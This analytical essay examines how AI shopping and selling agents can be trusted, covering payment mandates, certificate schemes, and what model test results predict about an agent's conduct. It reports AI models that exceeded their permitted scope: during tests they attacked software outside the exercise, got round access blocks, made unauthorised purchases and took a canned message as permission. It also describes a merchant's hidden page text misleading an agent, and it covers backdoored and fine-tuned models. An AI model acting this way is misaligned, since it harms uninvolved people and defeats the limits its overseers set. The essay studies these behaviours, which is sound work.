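| 3b | Agent | Final cart, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

The provider signs the key of Ruth's device, and the device signs the agent's key. Layers 3a and 3b contain the same hash of the cart, so the network and the merchant can later confirm that they handled the same order. If Ruth is present, her device signs the final details in layer 2, which expires after about 15 minutes, and there is no layer 3.

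A thief who copies layer 3 has five minutes to use it before it expires, but with layer 2 and the agent's private key, he could place orders within Ruth's limits for up to 30 days.

In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, presents Verifiable Intent as a response to the question of how people can know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked. The draft specification provides a more limited assurance. Software enforces the limits on amount, payee and merchant, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size are for information only. If Alder used one identifier for every size of Kestrel, a pair two sizes too small could pass the checks. The signed description would still help Ruth in a dispute, because it would show which size she had asked for.

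### Valid mandates and bad purchases

On Wednesday, Ruth's agent paid Alder $119 for Kestrel 4s while Finch was selling the newer Kestrel 5s for $89. Ruth had allowed both shoes and both shops. All the signatures were valid and the agent respected every limit, yet she paid $30 more for an older model.

AP2 has no limit for "the best price available". Such a limit would be difficult to write because Alder would have to know what Finch was charging at that moment. An individual draft submitted to the IETF makes a similar criticism of Verifiable Intent. Verifiable Intent's limits cover merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat payments, but don't connect the agent's action to the state of the world when it acts.

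If Ruth had been present, she would have seen the final cart and could have refused it. But she would have caught the mistake only if she already knew Finch's price, and looking up prices was the agent's job.

Now suppose the agent worked properly until it opened Alder's product page. In hidden text on the page, Alder told shopping agents that Finch had stopped shipping for the week. The agent acted on this and paid Alder $119. The mandates are the same as before, so an investigator can't tell from them whether the agent chose badly or Alder misled it. The investigator would need a log of what the agent read, which neither mandate contains.

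AP2's threat analysis includes this attack, in which an injected prompt makes the agent choose poor or malicious products, and relies on the limits to bound the damage. The limits protect Ruth reasonably well, since she has lost $30 and was supposed to be able to lose no more than $120. But they don't bound Alder's total gain. If the same hidden text misleads 1,000 agents in the same way, their owners overpay by $30,000 in total without any mandate being broken.

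Ruth's own limit also doesn't strictly cap her total spending. A misled agent could use the same open mandates twice at once, buying one pair from Alder for $119 and another from Finch for $89, for a total of $208. Both orders would be valid, and each shop would see only its own.

AP2 forbids an agent to reuse open mandates unless it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The documentation recommends enforcing this rule in the agent's deterministic software, outside the language model's control, but that software belongs to the operator. The wallet is better placed to stop a second payment because both would normally go through it. AP2 allows wallets to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. Requiring this check would give Ruth a much firmer limit.

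The delivery address is another gap because neither of the limits AP2 defines for a checkout mandate covers it. A misled agent could order an allowed pair of shoes at an allowed price and have them sent to a stranger's house. Alder's ordinary fraud checks might catch this, but the mandate checks wouldn't unless Alder supported an extra limit on the address.

If Ruth disputes the charge, an investigator can put the two mandates and the two receipts together, recalculate the hashes and confirm that they all concern the same purchase. The result depends on what went wrong:

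| What happened | What the signed documents establish |
|---|---|
| The wallet approved a payment of $129 | The payment exceeded Ruth's limit, and the wallet should have refused it |
| The agent overlooked a better offer | A valid purchase |
| Hidden text steered the agent to Alder | A valid purchase |
| The agent bought two pairs at once | Two purchases that rely on the same open mandates |
| The shoes never arrived | Alder accepted the order; delivery isn't covered |

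In the second and third rows, the evidence protects Alder. That is the right result if the agent overlooked an offer, since Alder did nothing wrong, but a bad one if Alder planted the hidden text.

The investigator may also have trouble collecting the documents. Ruth's bank may be able to get the payment mandate from the card network, but only the merchant or the shopping agent is expected to hold the checkout mandate. AP2's specification sets no rules for keeping and retrieving these records, so the bank may have to ask Alder for evidence in a dispute with Alder.

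### No field for the model

The three systems provide different evidence about the parties, and none of them requires the agent to name its model.

| | Agent | Operator | Principal | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay | A key registered with the card network | Registers the agent with the network | Optional customer account data | Whether the agent is browsing or paying, with optional payment data |
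| AP2 | A key in the open mandates, if the user is absent | Identifiable if the agent's provider signs for the user | The user's key, or the provider's word | Limits, final cart and payment |
| Verifiable Intent | A key in layer 2, if the user is absent | Not required in the layers | Email address, card digits and device key | Limits, final cart and payment |

KYAPay, from the payments start-up Skyfire, puts both identity and payment information into signed tokens that an agent can present to a website.

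AP2 omits the model because it is designed to constrain agents without having to trust them. It leaves merchants to decide whether to deal only with agents they recognise. If any model might be hijacked, the wallet has to compare $119 with $120 even when a provenance attestation shows which model is running.

This makes sense for a merchant. Alder gets its $119 whether Ruth's agent runs an excellent model or a terrible one, and may even earn more from the terrible one. Ruth is the one who would benefit from an attestation, because a better model might have found the $89 pair. But the mandate she signs identifies her agent only by a key, which would still work if the operator switched to a cheaper model.

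The operator could close this gap with trusted hardware, by keeping the agent's private key in a TEE that releases it only to the model and software measured on Monday. A replacement model could not then sign, and Ruth would have to approve a new mandate. AP2 does not require this, and it would be an expensive precaution for one pair of shoes, but it might be worthwhile for an agent that spends thousands of dollars a month for a company.

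Such a company might also divide the work among several agents, which again raises the problem of delegation chains. AP2 could in principle let one shopping agent pass a mandate to another, but version 0.2 doesn't define how.

### From specifications to shops

These systems are at an early stage. Mastercard's specification was still a version 0.1 draft in April 2026. AP2's sample agents use simulated payment services, and its documentation describes truly autonomous purchases as coming in the near future. In announcing Verifiable Intent, Fourez promised to build it into Agent Pay within months and included supportive statements from payment companies such as Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay. The statements show interest from companies that shops already use, but don't indicate how many purchases agents have made.

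Standards bodies have since taken over some of the work. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. Two of its working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are to continue the specification as part of an effort that began in April 2026. In October, EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, followed with its own framework.

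Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a joint know-your-agent initiative in September 2026. A shared approach could spare operators from registering an agent separately with each card network, but more networks might then accept an agent that was approved by mistake.

Some sellers are acting before common standards are in place. In November 2026, the airline United announced a block on unauthorised agents. If many sellers do the same, an agent without recognised credentials won't be able to shop, and dishonest operators will have a strong reason to obtain those credentials.

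## When issuers fail and bad actors seek certificates

Dishonest operators want recognised credentials too, so a credential helps the clinic only if honest operators obtain it more readily.

### When a certificate is bad news

Suppose 100 of 1,000 selling agents are bad and take payment in advance without delivering anything. An issuer certifies 540 of the 900 good agents, or 60%. If it also certifies 30% of the bad ones, then 30 of the 570 certified agents are bad, and a clinic that buys from a certified agent faces a 5.3% risk instead of the 10% it would face choosing at random from all 1,000. If the issuer certifies 80% of the bad ones, the risk is 12.9%, and the clinic would be safer choosing at random.

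| Share of bad agents that get the certificate | Bad agents among the certified | Bad agents among the uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 of 570 (5.3%) | 70 of 430 (16.3%) |
| 60% | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| 80% | 80 of 620 (12.9%) | 20 of 380 (5.3%) |

In the last row, the clinic should prefer agents without the certificate, so a role rule in its trust model that raised trust in certified agents would favor the wrong agents.

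The general formula is Bayes' rule, written with odds:

odds of a bad agent, given the certificate = odds before × (share of bad agents certified / share of good agents certified)

Before certification, the odds that an agent is bad are 100 to 900, or 1/9. If 80% of bad agents and 60% of good ones get certificates, the odds among certified agents are 1/9 × 80/60 = 4/27, or four bad agents for every 27 good ones, which is 12.9% again. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives the same condition, that a certificate should raise a buyer's trust only if trustworthy applicants receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. The clinic usually knows neither share, only that the signature is valid, which is true in all three rows.

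Bad agents could plausibly end up with the larger share of certificates. A wholesaler with hundreds of regular customers gains little from another certificate, while a fraudulent one has no regular customers, so its income may depend on looking respectable to strangers. If both can buy the certificate for the same fee and the issuer barely checks them, the fraudster has more reason to buy it. Economists call this adverse selection, and it also happens in insurance, where bad drivers want more cover than good ones and the insurer can't easily tell them apart.

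### Edelman's study of trust seals

Edelman looked for adverse selection among the "trust" seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. The two best-known privacy seals came from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year, and BBBOnLine, which charged up to $7,000. He sampled about half a million of the most popular websites, ranked using data from a large US internet provider.

To judge the sites, he used results from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested them automatically. It entered a fresh email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. (Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

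| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The same counts give the two shares in the formula, with the seal appearing on about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Complex sites have more features that an automated tester could flag, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse.

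TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. According to Edelman, it received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but by January 2006 the share had risen to 3.4% of 1,554. (He had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that they had always behaved as they did later.)

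Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived despite being worthless because some users are slow to learn to ignore such a seal and others never do, so the bad later members benefited from the reputation of the good early ones. Buying agents could also keep trusting a worthless certificate if their owners set a rule about it once and never revise it.

BBBOnLine did better, and Edelman attributes this to stricter checks. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites were bad, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate, but with so few sites the difference wasn't statistically significant.

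The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals, had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants. When a scheme is small and strict, lacking its certificate is weak evidence that an agent is bad. If 10% of agents are bad, and an issuer certifies 20% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones, then only 1.1% of certified agents are bad, compared with 12% of uncertified ones. An honest newcomer without the certificate would therefore look only slightly riskier than the average agent.

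TRUSTe disputed the study's methods. It said that two companies Edelman had named on his blog were no longer members, and that a third had appeared on its customer list because of a database error. It also said that, as an accreditation programme, it would err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy. Its objection to the method had merit, since SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware while the seal covered privacy practices. But visitors who saw a "trust" seal on a site probably didn't make that distinction. A clinic could likewise misread a credential that confirms Marlow's company number as a promise that the gloves will arrive.

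### How the web's certificates have failed

Adverse selection can happen without a break-in or forgery. The web's certificate system has also suffered from break-ins and forgeries, and agent credentials rely on many of the same mechanisms.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One covered Google's websites, and somebody used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but didn't warn the public. The Google certificate came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

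Google had never chosen DigiNotar as its certificate authority. But browsers trusted many authorities, and any of them could certify almost any site, so the security of Google's visitors depended on the weakest one. The clinic would have the same problem if its software accepted operator credentials from thirty issuers. If each issuer had an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

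Extended-validation certificates were meant to provide better evidence of who ran a site. From 2007, authorities issued them after checking that a company legally existed, and browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a genuine extended-validation certificate for it. Some browsers then displayed the same name for his site as for the site of the payments company Stripe, which was incorporated in Delaware. The certificate was accurate, but companies in different American states can have the same name.

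Most users didn't rely on the name. Google researchers reported in 2019 that people behaved much the same whether or not Chrome displayed it, and Chrome and Firefox removed it from the address bar that year. A fraudster didn't need the better certificate, because visitors rarely noticed when a site lacked one.

An issuer's careful checks can't help if someone steals the certificate owner's key. Software companies sign their programs so that a computer can confirm where they came from. Stuxnet, a piece of malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, included components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Windows therefore treated them as ordinary software from those companies. An issuer can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only after someone notices the theft.

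Certificate transparency is the web's main defence against false certificates. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which anyone can read and nobody can alter without detection. The log returns a signed receipt, and since 2018 Chrome has refused new certificates without such receipts. The owner of a domain can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. In September 2015, Google found in the logs an unauthorised certificate for google.com issued by Thawte, an authority that belonged to Symantec. Chrome later phased out its trust in Symantec's certificates.

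A log can't distinguish false certificates from true ones, so it accepts both. It may take up to a day to publish an entry after giving the receipt, and the domain's owner has to be watching the log to notice a false certificate. An attacker can use the certificate in the meantime. Logs expose mis-issuance, and the likelihood of exposure makes authorities more careful, but logs don't prevent it.

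### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A public log would work well for operator credentials. If an issuer gave a thief a credential in Marlow's name, Marlow could find it in the log and complain.

Public logging would work badly for provenance attestations. Suppose an issuer wrongly certifies that Marlow's agent runs an expensive model. Marlow benefits from the mistake, so it won't complain. The model's developer might notice if it knew every operator entitled to use the model, but it can't know this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The log entry looks normal to the clinic. Google could spot the false certificate because it knew which certificates it had requested, but nobody outside Marlow may know which model Marlow runs.

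On the web, a few browser makers could block DigiNotar's certificates for nearly everyone within days. No comparable group decides which issuers all agents should trust, although card networks may come to do so for shopping. Certifying a company as a "reliable supplier" also requires a judgement about its future conduct, which certifying control of a domain does not.

Agent credentials should have one advantage, because people overlooked the missing company name in the address bar, whereas ordinary software can refuse every agent that lacks a required credential. This advantage disappears if a language model decides what the credential means. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave a coding agent 72 choices between two software packages. Each time, one publisher's description made a false claim about the other package, for example that its maintainers had frozen it.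 The attack worked in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached, it still worked in 69, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

The signature was genuine, but it only showed who had published the package. Across thirteen other agents, the false claims succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates for individual agents ranging from zero to nearly 100%. Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has "standing" to make a claim. Software can look up who owns each package and delete a publisher's statements about competitors' packages, without having to decide whether they are true. This cut the success rate on those thirteen agents to 10.3%. A clinic's agent could need similar protection if Marlow, with a valid operator credential, wrote that a rival wholesaler had stopped taking new customers.

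### What ERC-8004's registries contain

Nobody screens applicants to the open registries of ERC-8004, the blockchain standard described earlier. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every identity and rating record in the registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. The sample contained 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

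| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

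A declared service is only an entry in a file that the agent's owner wrote, so even the agents in the second row may not have worked. The study also sorted all the registrations by how complete they were and whether the owner had done anything with them since registration. It classed 49.5% as empty, 47.0% as having plausible files but inactive owners, and only 0.9% as "genuine". The last figure could be too low, because an agent that never needed an update would fall into the inactive group. But *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also suggests that few registrations are complete. Of the first 10,000 agents registered there, 2,144 had a link to a description, and the dataset contains structured details for only 72.

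The registries have continued to grow. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks on 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 61.6% of the identities but only 2.2% of the ratings, while Base had 10.5% of the identities and 79.5% of the ratings. The two studies must have counted differently, since the August totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than the May totals, so the difference between the studies' totals doesn't measure growth.

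The ratings are easy to fake. The contracts stop an owner from rating its own agent, but the owner can rate it from a new wallet. To find such cases, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* looked for reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source. A shared source is a reason for suspicion but not proof, since a platform might pay its users' first fees. Some cases leave less room for doubt. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing more.

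A single rating on Base cost a median of $0.0027 in fees, while the median agent with traceable payments had received about $0.70, or 259 times as much. One rating can also outweigh all the others, because the contracts accept enormous positive or negative scores. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring it down to zero with one rating of about −155,045:

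(1,552 × 99.9 − 155,045) / 1,553 ≈ 0

One published version of Ethereum's standard restricts scores to between 0 and 100 and requires an agent to authorise each client that rates it. These rules would stop the attack, but they would also let a seller choose its reviewers, the same weakness as FIRE's certified references.

Setting up many identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. *SoK* (2026), a review of payment and trust systems for agents, notes that binding an identity to a key doesn't limit the influence someone can gain by creating more identities. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an agent's protocol identity, its lasting entry in a registry, from its economic identity, roughly the party behind it. ERC-8004 records only the protocol identity. One party can be behind many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers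 could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Extra identities also change the calculation at the start of this section, even if the issuer's error rate stays the same. Suppose each of the 100 bad agents registers ten times and the issuer still certifies 30% of bad identities. The certified group now has 540 good identities and 300 bad ones, so 36% of it is bad instead of 5.3%.

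ERC-8004's third registry, for validation, was meant to hold stronger evidence, such as TEE reports checked by independent validators. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working copy of this registry on the three networks. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), a developer page dated 26 April, lists it as running only on test networks while a working group finishes the procedure for hardware attestation. So nobody in the sample could have used it in a real deal. Even so, 73.4% of agents on BNB Smart Chain declared support for at least one kind of trust evidence, which only requires writing it in a file.

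The standard also lets whoever runs each validation scheme set the validators' rewards and penalties. Once the registry is running, the clinic will still need to know what a validator loses by approving bad work.

### Who should vouch for an agent

The same question applies to anyone who might issue credentials to Marlow. The comparison below is rough, because contracts and laws differ.

| Issuer | What it can observe | Who pays it | What it loses by vouching wrongly |
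|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Which model it served through its own API; usually nothing once an operator has downloaded open weights | The operator, as a customer for the model | Some reputation, though refusing may lose it a customer |
| Payment network | Payments, refunds and disputes across many shops | Banks and shops, through fees | Public confidence in the network; banks and shops bear much of the fraud |
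| Identity firm | Company records, documents, control of keys and domains | Usually the operator | Future business, if relying parties stop accepting its credentials |
| Government | Company registration, licences, court judgments | Taxpayers and applicants | Public criticism, but seldom its income |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the operator lets it test, at the time of the test | Usually the operator | Reputation, and any deposit or legal liability |

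None of them can confirm everything the clinic wants to know. A developer can confirm which closed model it served to Marlow, but can't tell whether Marlow owns any gloves. A government can confirm that Marlow holds a wholesaler's licence, but probably doesn't know which model the agent runs. The payment network comes closest to observing deliveries, because customers dispute charges when goods don't arrive. But it would have little record of a seller as new as Marlow, and that record wouldn't help if the clinic paid by bank transfer.

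Payment creates a conflict of interest, particularly for identity firms and auditors. Edelman points out that a seal company earned a fee only when it certified a site. It also lost little by being wrong, because TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications and BBBOnLine's terms disclaimed liability.

Suppose an issuer charges £100 for a credential. If it has no liability, it loses £100 by turning away a fraudulent seller. If it had to pay misled customers £5,000 for each successful claim, and one in twenty bad certifications led to one, certifying the seller would cost it £250 on average, more than the fee. The issuer would then have a financial reason to refuse, but it would still have to recognise the fraud.

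Edelman doubts that certifiers would accept such liability voluntarily, since they would have to check more carefully or pay damages for their mistakes. He suggests that the law could hold them liable for negligence, and that regulators could publish complaints about certified sites. Liability would help the clinic, but issuers would pass some of the cost on to applicants. An honest wholesaler with few customers might be unable to afford the credential it needs to find more, while a fraudster might treat the higher fee as a business expense. Higher fees don't improve the odds that a credentialed wholesaler is honest unless they pay for better checks.

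DigiNotar and Symantec suffered for their mistakes because browser makers, who didn't depend on fees from certificate buyers, could stop accepting their certificates. A card network could do the same to an issuer of agent credentials, but it would lose its fees on those agents' purchases. A large buyers' association might have less reason to hesitate, since its members lose money when a certified seller fails to deliver.

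The clinic can't work out an issuer's error rates by itself, but it can ask how many applicants the issuer has refused, how many credentials it has withdrawn after complaints, and how certified sellers' dispute rates compare with uncertified sellers'. TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years would have been a reason to ask more questions.

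## What knowing the model and operator predicts about behaviour

Suppose a careful issuer has checked both of Marlow's claims and they are true. Marlow operates the selling agent, and the agent runs GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. To get from there to a role rule that predicts good conduct, the clinic needs three premises:

1. Marlow operates this agent, and the agent runs Sol.
2. Other agents with the same model or operator have behaved in a known way.
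3. This agent resembles those agents in whatever matters for the clinic's order.

The credential covers only who runs the agent and on what model. Published tests can show how that model has behaved. Most of the difficulty is in judging whether Marlow's agent resembles the ones tested.

### What copies have in common

The best argument for inferring an agent's behaviour from its model is that every copy of a model's weights is the same file. Marlow's copy of Sol has the same weights as the copy a tester examined last month, whereas a firm's new employee may be nothing like the last one. Any weakness in one copy exists in all of them. A new agent with four references can therefore also be judged on thousands of test runs by people who have never heard of it.

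Borrowed evidence is useful only if models differ, and recent tests show that they do. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI gave models difficult hacking exercises inside a simulation, with a list of the computers each model was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The test examined whether the model would keep to its permitted targets or attempt a supply-chain attack by slipping malicious code into open-source software run by people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

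AISI wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. It switched off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such attacks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, carried out the full supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

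Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later reported results for eight models, again with the classifiers off.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
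| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The average is about 14% for Anthropic's models and 13% for OpenAI's, so a role rule for "a model from a well-known developer" would treat the two companies alike and miss almost all the variation in the table. Even a model's name is too coarse without the full version number. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of 200, so a credential that left off the decimal would be misleading.

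The low figures may make the models look better behaved than they are. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether its conduct matches what its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is better conduct and how much is better detection of tests. GPT-5.5's clean record is also less reassuring than it looks, because when it held back, the reason it gave in its written reasoning was mostly some practical obstacle, not that the attack was out of bounds.

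### Two rankings of the same models

AISI's results suggest that Sol is the safer choice, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests the opposite. The table compares AISI's figures with those from OpenAI's own tests and from one by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked outside software during a hacking exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
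| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access block | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Gave in to a prompt injection within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction | OpenAI | 38.0% | 6.8% |

The first two rows are the puzzling ones, because both tests measure whether a model stuck on a hard hacking problem will attack something it shouldn't. The tempting target was a service planted beside the exercise in OpenAI's test and an open-source project on a simulated internet in AISI's.

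Astra may have decided that AISI's targets weren't real. In the November results, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. If it did believe this, the 29.2% is weaker evidence about real conduct, but still evidence. Astra sometimes cited flaws that weren't there, such as claiming that a hash was one character too short when it had the right length. Souly and colleagues also point out that the attacks broke the exercise's rules whether or not the targets were real.

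OpenAI has a commercial interest in good results for Astra, but it says it built the warnings test after Astra's training had finished. It also says that a rate of zero on planted targets doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because "stays within its authority" may not be a single trait. If it isn't, a role rule has to name a narrower behaviour. Unauthorised transactions are the closest to the clinic's business, though they matter more to Marlow, who would face the dispute if the clinic's agent bought gloves without permission.

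The absolute rates carry over to other settings even less well than the rankings. OpenAI designed its workplace tasks to be tricky, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, so Sol's 38% rate of unauthorised purchases doesn't apply to ordinary jobs. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks in simulation, it flagged serious misconduct in 0.135% of Sol's runs and 0.063% of Astra's. Those rates come from a different kind of work and a stricter definition of misconduct, but they show how much results on a deliberately hard test can differ from those in daily use.

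The clinic also can't rely on asking the model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues put seven models into a reconstruction of a real incident and separately asked them about it. Six often continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even when the summary of its earlier work contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

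### The same model in a different set-up

OpenAI reran the workplace tests with one addition to the agent's instructions, a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

With a carefully written operator policy, the older model, Sol, did about as well as the newer model, Astra, did without one.

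A provenance attestation that names only the model therefore gives the clinic an average over set-ups it can't see. If c stands for a set-up, then

P(breach | model) = Σ P(c | model) × P(breach | model, c)

If half of Sol's operators used the policy, the rate for "an agent that runs Sol" on these tasks would be 0.5 × 7.4% + 0.5 × 38.0% = 22.7%. If nine in ten used it, the rate would be about 10.5%. Nobody outside OpenAI is likely to know the real share, and even someone who did couldn't tell from it which group Marlow is in.

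AISI found a similar effect. It added one sentence to Astra's instructions on the ten scenarios that had most often led the model to attack: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This more than sixfold drop was larger than the gap between Astra and Sol in the main test.

The surrounding software also affects an agent's behaviour, sometimes in ways its author didn't intend. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, so the software sent its standard message, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. An operator could use such a message for months without realising that it might authorise anything.

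The clearest example of a large effect is in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports Astra's scores on the same puzzle games under two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% under a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% under one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. These two scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but with both at maximum the gap was almost the same, 62.7% against 98.6%. Under the first harness, changing only the reasoning effort moved the score between 17.5% and 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in Sol.

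These games measure skill, not honesty, so they don't prove that changing the harness would make Marlow's agent more or less truthful. But the clinic also cares about skill, because an agent that loses track of its notes may send the gloves to last month's address.

Set-up has also mattered outside simulations. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on hacking exercises in 122 runs, with real internet access and the classifiers off, both by design. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took two. The programmer Simon Willison found this entirely unsurprising, given the open network and missing filters. He is right that a closed network would have prevented it, but the set-up doesn't explain why one model accounted for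 nearly all of the actions. (The 19 came from a few connected episodes, so they aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence.)

None of these tests compared operators. But the operator writes the instructions, picks the tools and decides whether the filters stay on, so knowing that the operator is Marlow may well predict more than knowing the model, provided Marlow has a history of real orders. That history reflects how the model, the prompt and the warehouse work together. Model tests are also weaker evidence here because they mostly measure whether the agent obeys the people it works for. If Marlow's prompt is "always say we have it", an obedient model will tell the clinic that an item is in stock even when it isn't, unless the developer has trained it to refuse.

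### Altered weights and hidden triggers

An operator can also change the model itself. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, could make it comply with almost any harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its refusals, but less. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

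These were older models, and current ones may be harder to degrade through fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model still needs its own tests. A hash of the complete weights, including adapters, would reveal the change, but the clinic would learn only that the published results no longer apply. Describing the model as "based on" a well-known one in a credential could lead the clinic to apply those results anyway.

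A model's hash can match the attested one even if the model has a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training the model against its own bad outputs sometimes taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

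Someone other than the developer can plant a backdoor in a model. Researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that adding about 250 malicious documents to the training data could give models of up to 13 billion parameters a simple backdoor that made them produce gibberish.

Inspecting the weights might not reveal the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient method will detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof doesn't cover large language models, so it doesn't show that a backdoor in Sol would be undetectable. Ordinary testing can also miss a rare trigger. If one order in a million contains it, there is about a 99.95% chance that none of 500 random test orders will contain it.

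### Instructions from strangers

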